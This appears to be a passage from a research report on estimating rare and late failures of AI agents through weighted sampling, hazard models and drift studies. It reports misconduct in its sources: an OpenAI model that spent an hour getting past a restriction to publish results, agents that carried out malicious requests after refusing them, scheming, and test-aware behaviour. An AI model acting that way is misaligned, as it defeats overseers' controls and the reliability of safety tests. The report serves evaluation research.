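A weighted estimate of zero needs the same caution. The paper lists a harm probability of zero for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request, and 14% for a rewording of it. If 1,000 answers from an altered model contain no failures, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the altered model's failure rate. That limit doesn't apply to the original model, because it may fail in ways that the altered one doesn't.

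### Reaching rarer outputs step by step

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from statistical physics that doesn't require altering the model. They tested it on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained to write simple children's stories. The "failure" was hard-to-read text, measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. A score of 14 corresponds to the reading level of a university student.

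All the trials were 100-token continuations of the same opening, about a rhinoceros in a forest. The method turns one continuation into the next as follows:

1. Cut the current continuation at a random point, and let the model write a new ending.
2. If the new version has a higher score, keep it.
3. If it has a lower score, keep it with probability e^(b × (new score − old score)), and otherwise go back to the old version.

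The number b sets how strongly the process favours difficult text. With b = 0.5, for example, a new version that scores two points lower has a 37% chance of being kept. After enough steps, a continuation with score s appears in proportion to its original probability times e^(bs). The tester can therefore calculate its weight, e^(−bs) times a constant, without knowing any token probabilities. Dorman and colleagues increased b in ten stages and calculated the constants from the overlap between the scores at different stages. They also used a version that favours low scores to study unusually easy text.

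The method generated about 8 million continuations. Dorman and colleagues compared these with about 4 million plain samples, which took a similar number of tokens because each step of the method rewrites only half a continuation on average. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the method reached texts with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. The plain samples can check such estimates only down to about one in a million.

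The 8 million continuations are also not independent trials, because each one shares its beginning with the one before. When Dorman and colleagues compared their results with those from half as many steps, some estimates for the rarest scores changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Ten million plain trials would estimate a rate of 10⁻⁵ much more precisely, but plain sampling could not usefully estimate a rate of 10⁻¹⁴.

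Some runs got stuck. The most difficult texts were often long repetitions of one syllable, such as "Trurururu". Nearly any change to these texts lowered the score, so a run strongly biased towards high scores rarely moved on to others. A run stuck on one kind of failure can miss the others, as version 2 does in the password example.

The method also needs a score that rises gradually. A score that only marks answers as safe or unsafe can't guide the process until an unsafe answer happens to appear. Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. A word count would favour failures that contain those words and could miss a harmful answer in ordinary language.

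In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also sample only from the original model. At intervals, they devote more of their samples to unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

Sampling in two stages can make a rare failure easier to measure. Suppose one answer in 1,000 begins by agreeing to a harmful request, and one in 1,000 of those becomes harmful, for an overall rate of one in a million. If a tester starts 10,000 answers, about ten will agree. If the tester then continues each of those ten 1,000 times, about ten of the 10,000 continuations will be harmful. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate of one in a million. A plain sample of 20,000 answers would have only a 2% chance of containing any harmful answer. But the two-stage estimate depends on about ten different beginnings, and the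 extra sampling would not cover harmful answers that start with an apparent refusal.

### Using patterns in the failures

Kim and colleagues change which queries they ask but do not change the model. They took nine templates for school mathematics problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by varying the names and numbers. Each version is one trial. The model answers it several times, and the trial counts as a failure if the majority answer is wrong or the vote is tied.

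Often, most of a model's failures on a problem template shared one detail. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In one of these versions, the model had to find 2/7 of 84 and answered 12 instead of 24. Single values also accounted for 86% of the failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another template and 81% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a third.

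The method starts by choosing every name and number at random. After each round, it makes the names and numbers in the versions that failed more likely to be chosen in the next. After ten rounds, it estimates the overall failure rate, weighting each failure to correct for how much more or less often the method chose that version than random selection would have.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with voting over 16 answers per problem. On the same template, the saving was a factor of 2.8 with 8 answers, and there was almost none with 4. The median saving was a factor of about 4.6 across all 17 reported combinations of model and template, using the largest number of votes for each model and 10% random selection. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves consistent errors, which are easier to target, but a user who gets only one answer is exposed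 to both.

To check the intervals, Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to every version and simulated new tests by drawing from these. They took the rate across a billion such draws as the true rate, and reported savings only for settings in which 98% to 100% of the 99% intervals contained it. This is a reasonable way to show what the method can achieve, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't discard the settings that fail this check, so some of the tester's intervals may be less reliable than the published ones.

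Most of the failure rates the paper measures are 0.01% or higher, at least ten times the 0.001% allowed by the "five nines" (99.999% reliability) in its title. These measurements can still distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

At lower failure rates, the method may not work because it needs at least one observed failure before it can target its sampling. If the failure rate is 10⁻⁵, a first round of 100,000 problems, the largest size Kim and colleagues used, has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and the next round would then be no better targeted than the first. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to measure a known failure, but in this form it doesn't reduce the number needed to find the first example.

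### What each method needs and can miss

| Method | What the tester needs | Lowest rate that the comparison could check | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The model's parameters, token probabilities and a judge | About 1 in 10,000 | Kinds of answer that the altered model rarely gives |
| Dorman and colleagues | Complete answers, the ability to restart from any point, and a gradual score | About 1 in a million | Failures with ordinary scores, or far from where the process gets stuck |
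| Kim and colleagues | Control over the queries, and known correct answers | About 1 in 10,000 | Failures on details found too late or not varied at all |

These requirements limit who can use each method. Outside testers often have only a model's answers, not its parameters, so the method of Angell and colleagues is mainly for developers and for open models. Dorman and colleagues say that their method can work through an ordinary paid API, but the service would have to let the tester supply the beginning of an answer. The method of Kim and colleagues needs only ordinary queries and answers, but it works best when the tester can break the queries into parts and vary each one.

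All three also require the tester to define the failure beforehand. A judge set up to detect harmful answers won't flag an agent that has started leaving messages for other agents, as one did in AISI's exercise, unless someone has instructed it to check for that. More efficient sampling doesn't remove this limitation, so reading a plain sample of transcripts may still be the better way to find unexpected problems.

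Weighting can also magnify a judge's false alarm. In the password example, about half the answers from version 1 are safe, and each of those has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of them in a test of 100, that error adds 2/100, or 2 percentage points, to the estimated failure rate, which is 2,000 times the true rate. A person should read the flagged answers, about 50 in this example, starting with those that have the largest weights.

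## Which failures appear only in longer runs?

Weighted sampling can't measure a failure that begins only after hours of work if every trial ends sooner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example from limited, monitored internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. The company then wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and restored limited access.

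The model exceeded its permissions so that it could finish a task. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but the rules of a public benchmark required entrants to publish theirs. The model spent about an hour getting past a restriction and then published the results, so a ten-minute test would have ended before it succeeded.

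OpenAI concludes that evaluations should reflect the kinds of run that occur in real use, including their length. It doesn't say how many runs took place before the pause, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. It also says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but it doesn't give the number of runs in that period, so outsiders can't put an upper limit on the failure rate either.

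### The constant-hazard model

In the simplest model of long runs, the hazard rate never changes, and a longer run fails more often only because it has more steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for AI agents. If an agent has a half-life h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, where failing any one fails the whole task.

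The model can be checked against the *time horizons* published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% and 80% horizons as the task lengths at which it should succeed 50% and 80% of the time. Task length means the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent runs. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time.

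With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322, of the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant hazard | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction is close for the older model and more than three times too high for the newer one. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter, so the prediction is too high there as well.

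By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The fitted values of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, which gives 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is still well above 27 minutes. Ord found the discrepancy puzzling and thought sparse data might explain it.

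The data don't support the conclusion that hazards fall during a task. If they did fall, long runs would be safer per hour than short ones, and testers would have less reason to pay for long runs.

### Long tasks and late failures

METR compares short tasks with long ones, not the early and late parts of one run. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose the hazard is constant during each task, and at every task length 40% of tasks are hard and 60% are easy. The agent's half-life is 30 minutes on the hard tasks and 18 hours on the easy ones.

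| Task length | Success on the hard kind | Success on the easy kind | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 52% | 98% | 80% |
| 4 hours 46 minutes | 0.1% | 83% | 50% |
| 18 hours | 0% | 50% | 30% |

This invented agent has almost the same two horizons as Opus 4.5. Nearly all its successes on long tasks are on the easy kind, so its overall success rate falls slowly. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

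Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a logistic or Weibull horizon curve can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely the curve is measured. A large enough spread in difficulty will hide the rise.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the hazard on a task is constant, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of the chance that one does, which is also the chance that one run would succeed on a task twice as long. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for averages across them. The length at which two runs both succeed half the time should therefore be exactly half the ordinary 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, that length is 1/2^(1/k) of the horizon, which is 25% for a falling hazard with k = 0.5 and 71% for a rising one with k = 2.

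On METR's data, the median estimates for the leading models are about 76% in the original suite and 70% in its successor, which both suggest rising hazards. No model's 95% interval was entirely in the range for a falling hazard. In the original suite, the intervals for all five leading models were entirely in the range for a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, which are less likely to share a fault. In the newer suite, this was true of three of the five leading models that could be checked this way. When Zhao kept only the newer suite's tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely in the rising range.

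Even the positive results could mean either that hazards rise during a run or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an AI. Interpreting k as a hazard within a task assumes that a four-hour task begins like a two-hour task and then continues. METR never observes one task at two lengths, so its data can't test this assumption. Zhao's evidence is enough to reject the claim that METR's curves show a falling hazard, but it doesn't establish a rising one.

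### METR's newest figures

Estimates of these horizons have become less certain as models have improved. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were too few failures to estimate the upper limit precisely.

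Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, human time is a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI models. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.5, 27 minutes, falls within this range. If success rates hardly change across the range, a small error in the fitted curve could move the horizon a long way, so the 27-minute figure is weak evidence about any hazard.

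Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest time horizon update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at work needing judgment than at coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from the same month, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can work for 12 hours without going wrong. The horizon measures success at the task, and an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule.

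### The same task with more steps

A tester can separate the length of a run from the difficulty of the task by lengthening the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) did this with nine models and 10,664 runs on four kinds of artificial task. In one of them, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and can see each link only after reaching the one before. The table gives success rates for four of the models. Each entry appears to be based on 15 runs, judging by the percentages.

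| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

A constant hazard doesn't fit GPT-4o mini's results. The model succeeded in all 15 runs at four links, so its true success rate there was probably at least 82%. With a constant hazard, the rate at eight links would be the square of that, or at least 67%, but the observed rate was 20%. A tester who stopped at four links would have had no warning of this drop. The last row calls for caution, though, because it shows success rising on a longer chain, which no hazard can cause. That rise could be chance in so small a sample.

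Across all four kinds of task, a constant hazard was the best of three simple fits in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The hazard is the rate of first failures among runs that have not yet failed. Mittal nevertheless argues that it rises within runs, because the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. That drop doesn't show a rising hazard, because the averages include runs that had already gone wrong. Mittal also found that agents rarely recover from an error, so the share of correct steps would fall even with a constant hazard.

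Mittal's forecasts for other benchmarks should also be read with caution. They predict 42% success on eight-step tasks, supposedly from an average reliability of 61% per step, but that reliability would give a success rate of only 2% (0.61⁸). Averaging the success rates of very different models and tasks could produce 42%, but then no single per-step failure rate would describe them all.

### The reliability decay curve

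In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran a larger study with more realistic tasks. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four ranges of human completion time. Each model attempted each task three times with a standard agent program and three times with one that added a notepad for memory. This produced 23,392 completed runs.

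Their *reliability decay curve* plots pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, against task duration. Most of their published results use the single-run success rate instead. The table shows some of these results for the standard program. The last two columns give average scores from 0 to 1, with credit for partly finished work.

| Human time | Mean success, ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B | Software score | Document score |
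|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 75.8% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 47.5% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 22.2% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 79.8% | 34.3% | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The document scores hardly change because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a program), while software tasks that take a person the same time need 15 to 25.

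Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. For Qwen3 30B, they treat a long task as four short ones, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, compared with a measured 22%. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight of them did better than predicted on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. DeepSeek V3, for example, reached 85% where the prediction is 74%. The factor of four is also an assumption, since the human times differ by more than that. The study shows that success falls on longer tasks, but not that the hazard rises.

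Some of the additional failures also happen early in a run. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. A tester could observe such failures by running the agent briefly on a long task.

In the study's first trial, three models on free services reached their daily limits after finishing the short tasks but before getting to the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. Long runs are more likely than short ones to be missing from the results, so a report should state how many runs finished at each length.

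### The meltdown onset point

Khanal and colleagues also try to locate the moment when an agent stops making coherent progress. By *meltdown* they mean behaviour such as repeating the same calls, contradicting earlier observations or inventing the results of tools. They detect it from how varied the agent's recent tool calls are:

1. Take the agent's last five tool calls, and find the share p of each tool among them.
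2. Calculate the entropy, the sum of −p × log₂ p over the tools. It is zero if all five calls use one tool and rises as the calls spread over more tools.
3. The *meltdown onset point* is the first step at which the entropy is above 1.711 and also higher than it was five steps earlier.

Only a few values are possible with five calls, so it is easy to see what the threshold does.

| Different tools in five calls | Highest possible entropy | Above the threshold? |
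|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3 | 1.52 | No |
| 4 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.32 | Yes |

In practice, an agent counts as "melting down" when it uses at least four different tools in five calls and its calls were less varied five steps earlier. A programmer's normal routine can meet this definition. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads another file has used four tools in five calls. An agent that keeps making the same call, which is the first symptom on the paper's list, has an entropy of zero and never triggers the measure. The test program also cut the clearest loops short by ending runs that repeated an identical call three times within six steps.

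The definition requires entropy to rise by more than a set amount, which was meant to distinguish a meltdown from ordinary exploration. But calibration set that amount to zero, so any increase counts.

This weakness probably explains the study's most surprising result. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates, at 19% and 13%, but also the best scores. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that capable models use more kinds of tool. Longer runs also contain more groups of five calls, so the chance of crossing the threshold at least once grows with length even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. As defined, the onset point measures variety in tool use and shouldn't count as evidence of late collapse. A sounder measure would detect repeated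 arguments and contradictions, and would be checked against human readings of long runs.

### Drift after a competent start

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) recorded behaviour at every step, so its evidence of late failure is more direct. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in four simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. In one simulation, the model had to keep two randomly changing quantities near a target by adding to either one or waiting. At every step it saw the rules, the full history and a separate score for each quantity.

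In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near the target for 41 steps. It then added to the second at nearly every step, leaving it 227 above its target by step 100. In another run, it made almost every addition slightly larger than the last from step 31 on, and the quantity ended 10,978 too high. In a different simulation, the model had to build up two stores evenly. Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one store from step 11 to the end, and GPT-4o mini did the same from step 6 in a run with instructions to keep the stores balanced.

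The drift in the published examples began anywhere from step 6 to step 67. A ten-step test would have missed most of these cases, however often the tester repeated it. With only one quantity to control, both models mostly succeeded for all 100 steps, so length alone didn't cause the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose show that a model can be given every rule, start competently, and still go badly wrong later in the same run. They give no overall frequencies, saying only that some runs succeeded throughout and that many went well for tens of steps before deviating. They chose their examples to illustrate kinds of failure, so the examples can't be used to estimate a hazard rate. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

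### Measuring the hazard within runs

A tester with step-by-step records can estimate the hazard directly. For each stretch of the run, the estimate is the share of runs with no earlier failure that fail during that stretch. Kaplan–Meier curves use the same ratio.

Detecting failures that appear only late in a run takes many long runs. If 300 runs reach the eighth hour and none fails during it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1%, at 95% confidence, on the chance of failing in that hour. Those runs take 2,400 hours of agent time. Using the same time for 2,400 one-hour runs would provide no data on the eighth hour.

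In their AI marshmallow test, Bogdanov and colleagues went beyond survival curves and fitted a hazard model:

log-odds of giving in at step t = αₜ + effects of the model and the conditions

Each step has its own term αₜ, so the data determine whether the hazard rises, falls or stays level. The other terms adjust for differences between models. Without them, the hazard can appear to fall only because the weakest agents fail first and leave the group. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of hazard model and records how many other agents each agent has seen give in.

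*SafetyDrift* (2026) models rule violations with an *absorbing Markov chain*, in which an agent moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state, and can never leave the state of having broken a rule. The study found points of no return in some kinds of task but not all, and more drift in communication and data handling than in technical work. A monitor based on the model detected 94.7% of violations, with 3.7 steps of warning on average. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes other work in which failures cluster at one stage of a run and follow visible signs of strain, neither of which would happen if the hazard were constant.

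### Four causes of late failure

Several mechanisms can make a long run fail more often than a short one, and they require different tests and usually different remedies.

| Cause | Effect on the hazard | A test to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| More opportunities to fail | None: it is the same at every step | Restart the agent regularly and check that failures per step don't change |
| Accumulated errors | Rises after the first mistake | Plant a mistake in half the runs |
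| Forgotten instructions | Rises with distance from the instruction | Repeat the instruction late in half the runs |
| Persistence after an obstacle | Rises once the agent is blocked | Start many runs at the obstacle and let them continue |

If longer runs fail more often only because they offer more opportunities to fail, splitting a job into shorter pieces doesn't help by itself. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting jobs and calculate a gain of 13 percentage points for DeepSeek V3, whose success rate is 79.8% on the longest tasks and 92.9% on the shortest. But a job made of four pieces, each with a 92.9% chance of success, succeeds only 74% of the time. Splitting produces the gain only if someone can check each piece and repeat the ones that failed.

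A fresh start helps more when errors have accumulated. Mittal's finding that agents seldom recover from a mistake is consistent with accumulated errors, as are the runs in which GPT-4o mini kept increasing its own previous action. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start to imitate its recent actions instead of following the task. But neither study inserted errors at random, so a run may have contained an early mistake because it was harder from the start.

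OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember better kept a model within its limits for longer, although it gives no figures. One way to lose an instruction is *compaction*, in which the agent program replaces old parts of the record with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* points out that a summary written to preserve what the task needs may leave out a safety rule that hasn't yet come up. Mittal's results also suggest that shortening the record hurts performance, because success fell more steeply with length when agents saw only a recent part of it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that lose earlier constraints in this way when browsing the web, operating a computer or working with databases.

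*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) isolates forgetting with matched pairs of runs. In the first run, the current task states the safety rule. In the second, the rule appears only in the earlier history. A pair counts as forgetting if the agent finishes safely in the first run and unsafely in the second. If an agent breaks the rule 10% of the time in either condition, 9% of pairs will count as forgetting by chance, and another 9% will show the opposite pattern. The difference between the two counts is therefore a better measure of forgetting than the first count alone.

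An agent that still remembers a rule may also break it after being blocked. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refuse a malicious request in words and later in the same run begin to carry it out. A test that ended at the refusal would record a success. The paper attributes this behavior to agent programs that don't treat a refusal as a reason to stop, so the agent keeps planning.

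With this last cause, how long the agent continues after the obstacle matters more than the length of the whole run. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 transcript began at such an obstacle. A tester who suspects this kind of failure can likewise put the obstacle near the start and use the rest of the budget on what follows. In OpenAI's publishing case, each run would still have had to continue for at least an hour.

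## What does a stated failure point mean when the model's behaviour changes?

In the invented report on Larch-2, about 4,000 messages give a 95% chance of seeing at least one excessive refund. That figure applies to next month's messages only if the model still fails as often as it did in the test. Its failure rate may change during a run, after an update, between testing and real use, or when users and attackers change what they do.

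### Stationary and exchangeable trials

Behaviour is *stationary* if the probability of each outcome stays the same throughout the test and afterwards. Trials are *exchangeable* if every ordering of the same results is equally probable. If ten exchangeable trials contain one failure, the failure is as likely to occur on the tenth trial as on the first.

Independent trials with one fixed failure rate meet both conditions. If the test and all later trials are exchangeable, the behaviour is also stationary, but stationary behaviour doesn't guarantee exchangeable trials. For example, failures might come in bursts but have the same average frequency every week. The behaviour is then stationary, but the trials aren't exchangeable, because two adjacent trials are more likely to both fail than two distant ones.

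Most of the earlier methods need at least one of these conditions. The detection probability and the rule of three assume one fixed failure rate. The estimators for pass@k and pass^k assume exchangeability, because they treat any k of the n runs as equally good evidence. Pilditch requires exchangeability for optstop within each grouping of model and task, and asks testers to randomise the query order.

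Putting the queries in random order prevents a run of hard queries at the end from looking like a change in the model, but it can't remove a real change. If the provider updates the model halfway through the test, the later trials test a different model.

### Changes within a run

Suppose a model never fails in the first 200 steps of a run and then has a 2% chance of failing at each step. A tester who does 10,000 runs of 100 steps will find no failures. A single run of 400 steps has a 98% chance of failing (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), and about half of such runs will have failed by step 235.

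The 10,000 short runs are exchangeable with one another, so they support the claim that at most 0.03% of other 100-step runs fail. It would be a mistake to count their million steps as a million trials. The rule of three would then limit the failure rate to 3 in a million per step, and the risk in a 400-step run to 0.12%, but that calculation assumes that step 350 is no more likely to fail than step 50.

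A change within a run can also depend on something other than the number of steps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from spring 2026 in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself.

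The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. A test without an hour-long pause would have missed the bug, even if it ran for days.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of change between versions is now mainly of historical interest. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same tasks, including saying whether a number was prime. At first they used only primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy on 500 of them had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%.

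AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The test contained only primes, so the March version scored high and the June version scored low whether or not GPT-4 had lost an ability.

The revised paper added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy on the larger set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The model's June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which supports the objection for that version. The paper gives this total as 99.7%, apparently because its two shares were added incorrectly.

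The March version's 84% is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that labelled only those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84%. The researchers read the March version's working for eight numbers and found it mostly sound, but eight is too few to establish whether it used this shortcut.

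GPT-4's behaviour certainly changed. The June version mostly ignored the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Over the same three months, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, while GPT-4's fell. A failure rate measures behaviour, so a customer whose software relied on GPT-4's answers would have been right to worry, even if the model's underlying ability was the same.

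### Unannounced changes in served models

OpenAI had labelled the March and June models as different versions, but users may not know about other changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each one model as served by one provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over adjacent 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps.

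Monitoring turned up 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, about one endpoint in five would change within three months of a test. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is based on only 6.9 endpoint-years, so the 95% upper limit on its rate, by the rule of three, is still about 0.43 changes a year.

No one confirmed these changes. Two of the providers the researchers contacted replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

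Most endpoints don't reveal token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore looked for short prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. A tiny change in the model then makes one of the two tokens disappear from the answers. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

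These methods are cheap, and hourly checks with the second would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. But a shift in the first token doesn't show whether the rate of any particular failure has changed, so an alarm is a reason to retest.

### The same model served differently

A model's behaviour can change even when its parameters don't. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug introduced on 5 August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. A later change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which InfoQ (2025) reports reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

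Suppose a misdirected request fails one time in 10 and an ordinary request one time in 1,000. The overall failure rate would have risen more than ninefold, from 0.18% at first to 1.7% in the worst hour, with no change to the model. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company attributes this partly to Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes.

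The program around the model also affects the results users get. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and in April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Developers who used the models directly saw no change. A test of the model alone would have given the same results as before, even while Claude Code users were getting worse ones.

Anthropic had tested the new instruction for several weeks and found no decline. A broader set of evaluations later revealed a 3% drop on one of them. Small drops are easy to miss. A tester needs about 3,800 trials on each version to detect a fall from 70% to 67% with 80% power.

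### Changes between test and use

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by looking in the model's written reasoning for statements such as "this might be an alignment test". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it, which is the only one of the three that changes the failure rate.

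In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Training against *scheming* (covertly pursuing other goals) raised the share of samples with explicit awareness from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3. The largest rise, from 2% to 20.6%, came in an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training.

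Newer figures for how often models suspect a test vary with the test and the model. *SayDo* (2026) gives models dangerous tasks in simulated robot control. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the model suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of those where it acted and saw the results. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests.

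These shares count only what the model writes down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that they may be an unreliable measure of awareness.

It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But the tasks that look most like tests may also have the most obvious dangers, which would produce the same difference. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be correct, but poured the liquid after deciding that the evaluation probably called for it.

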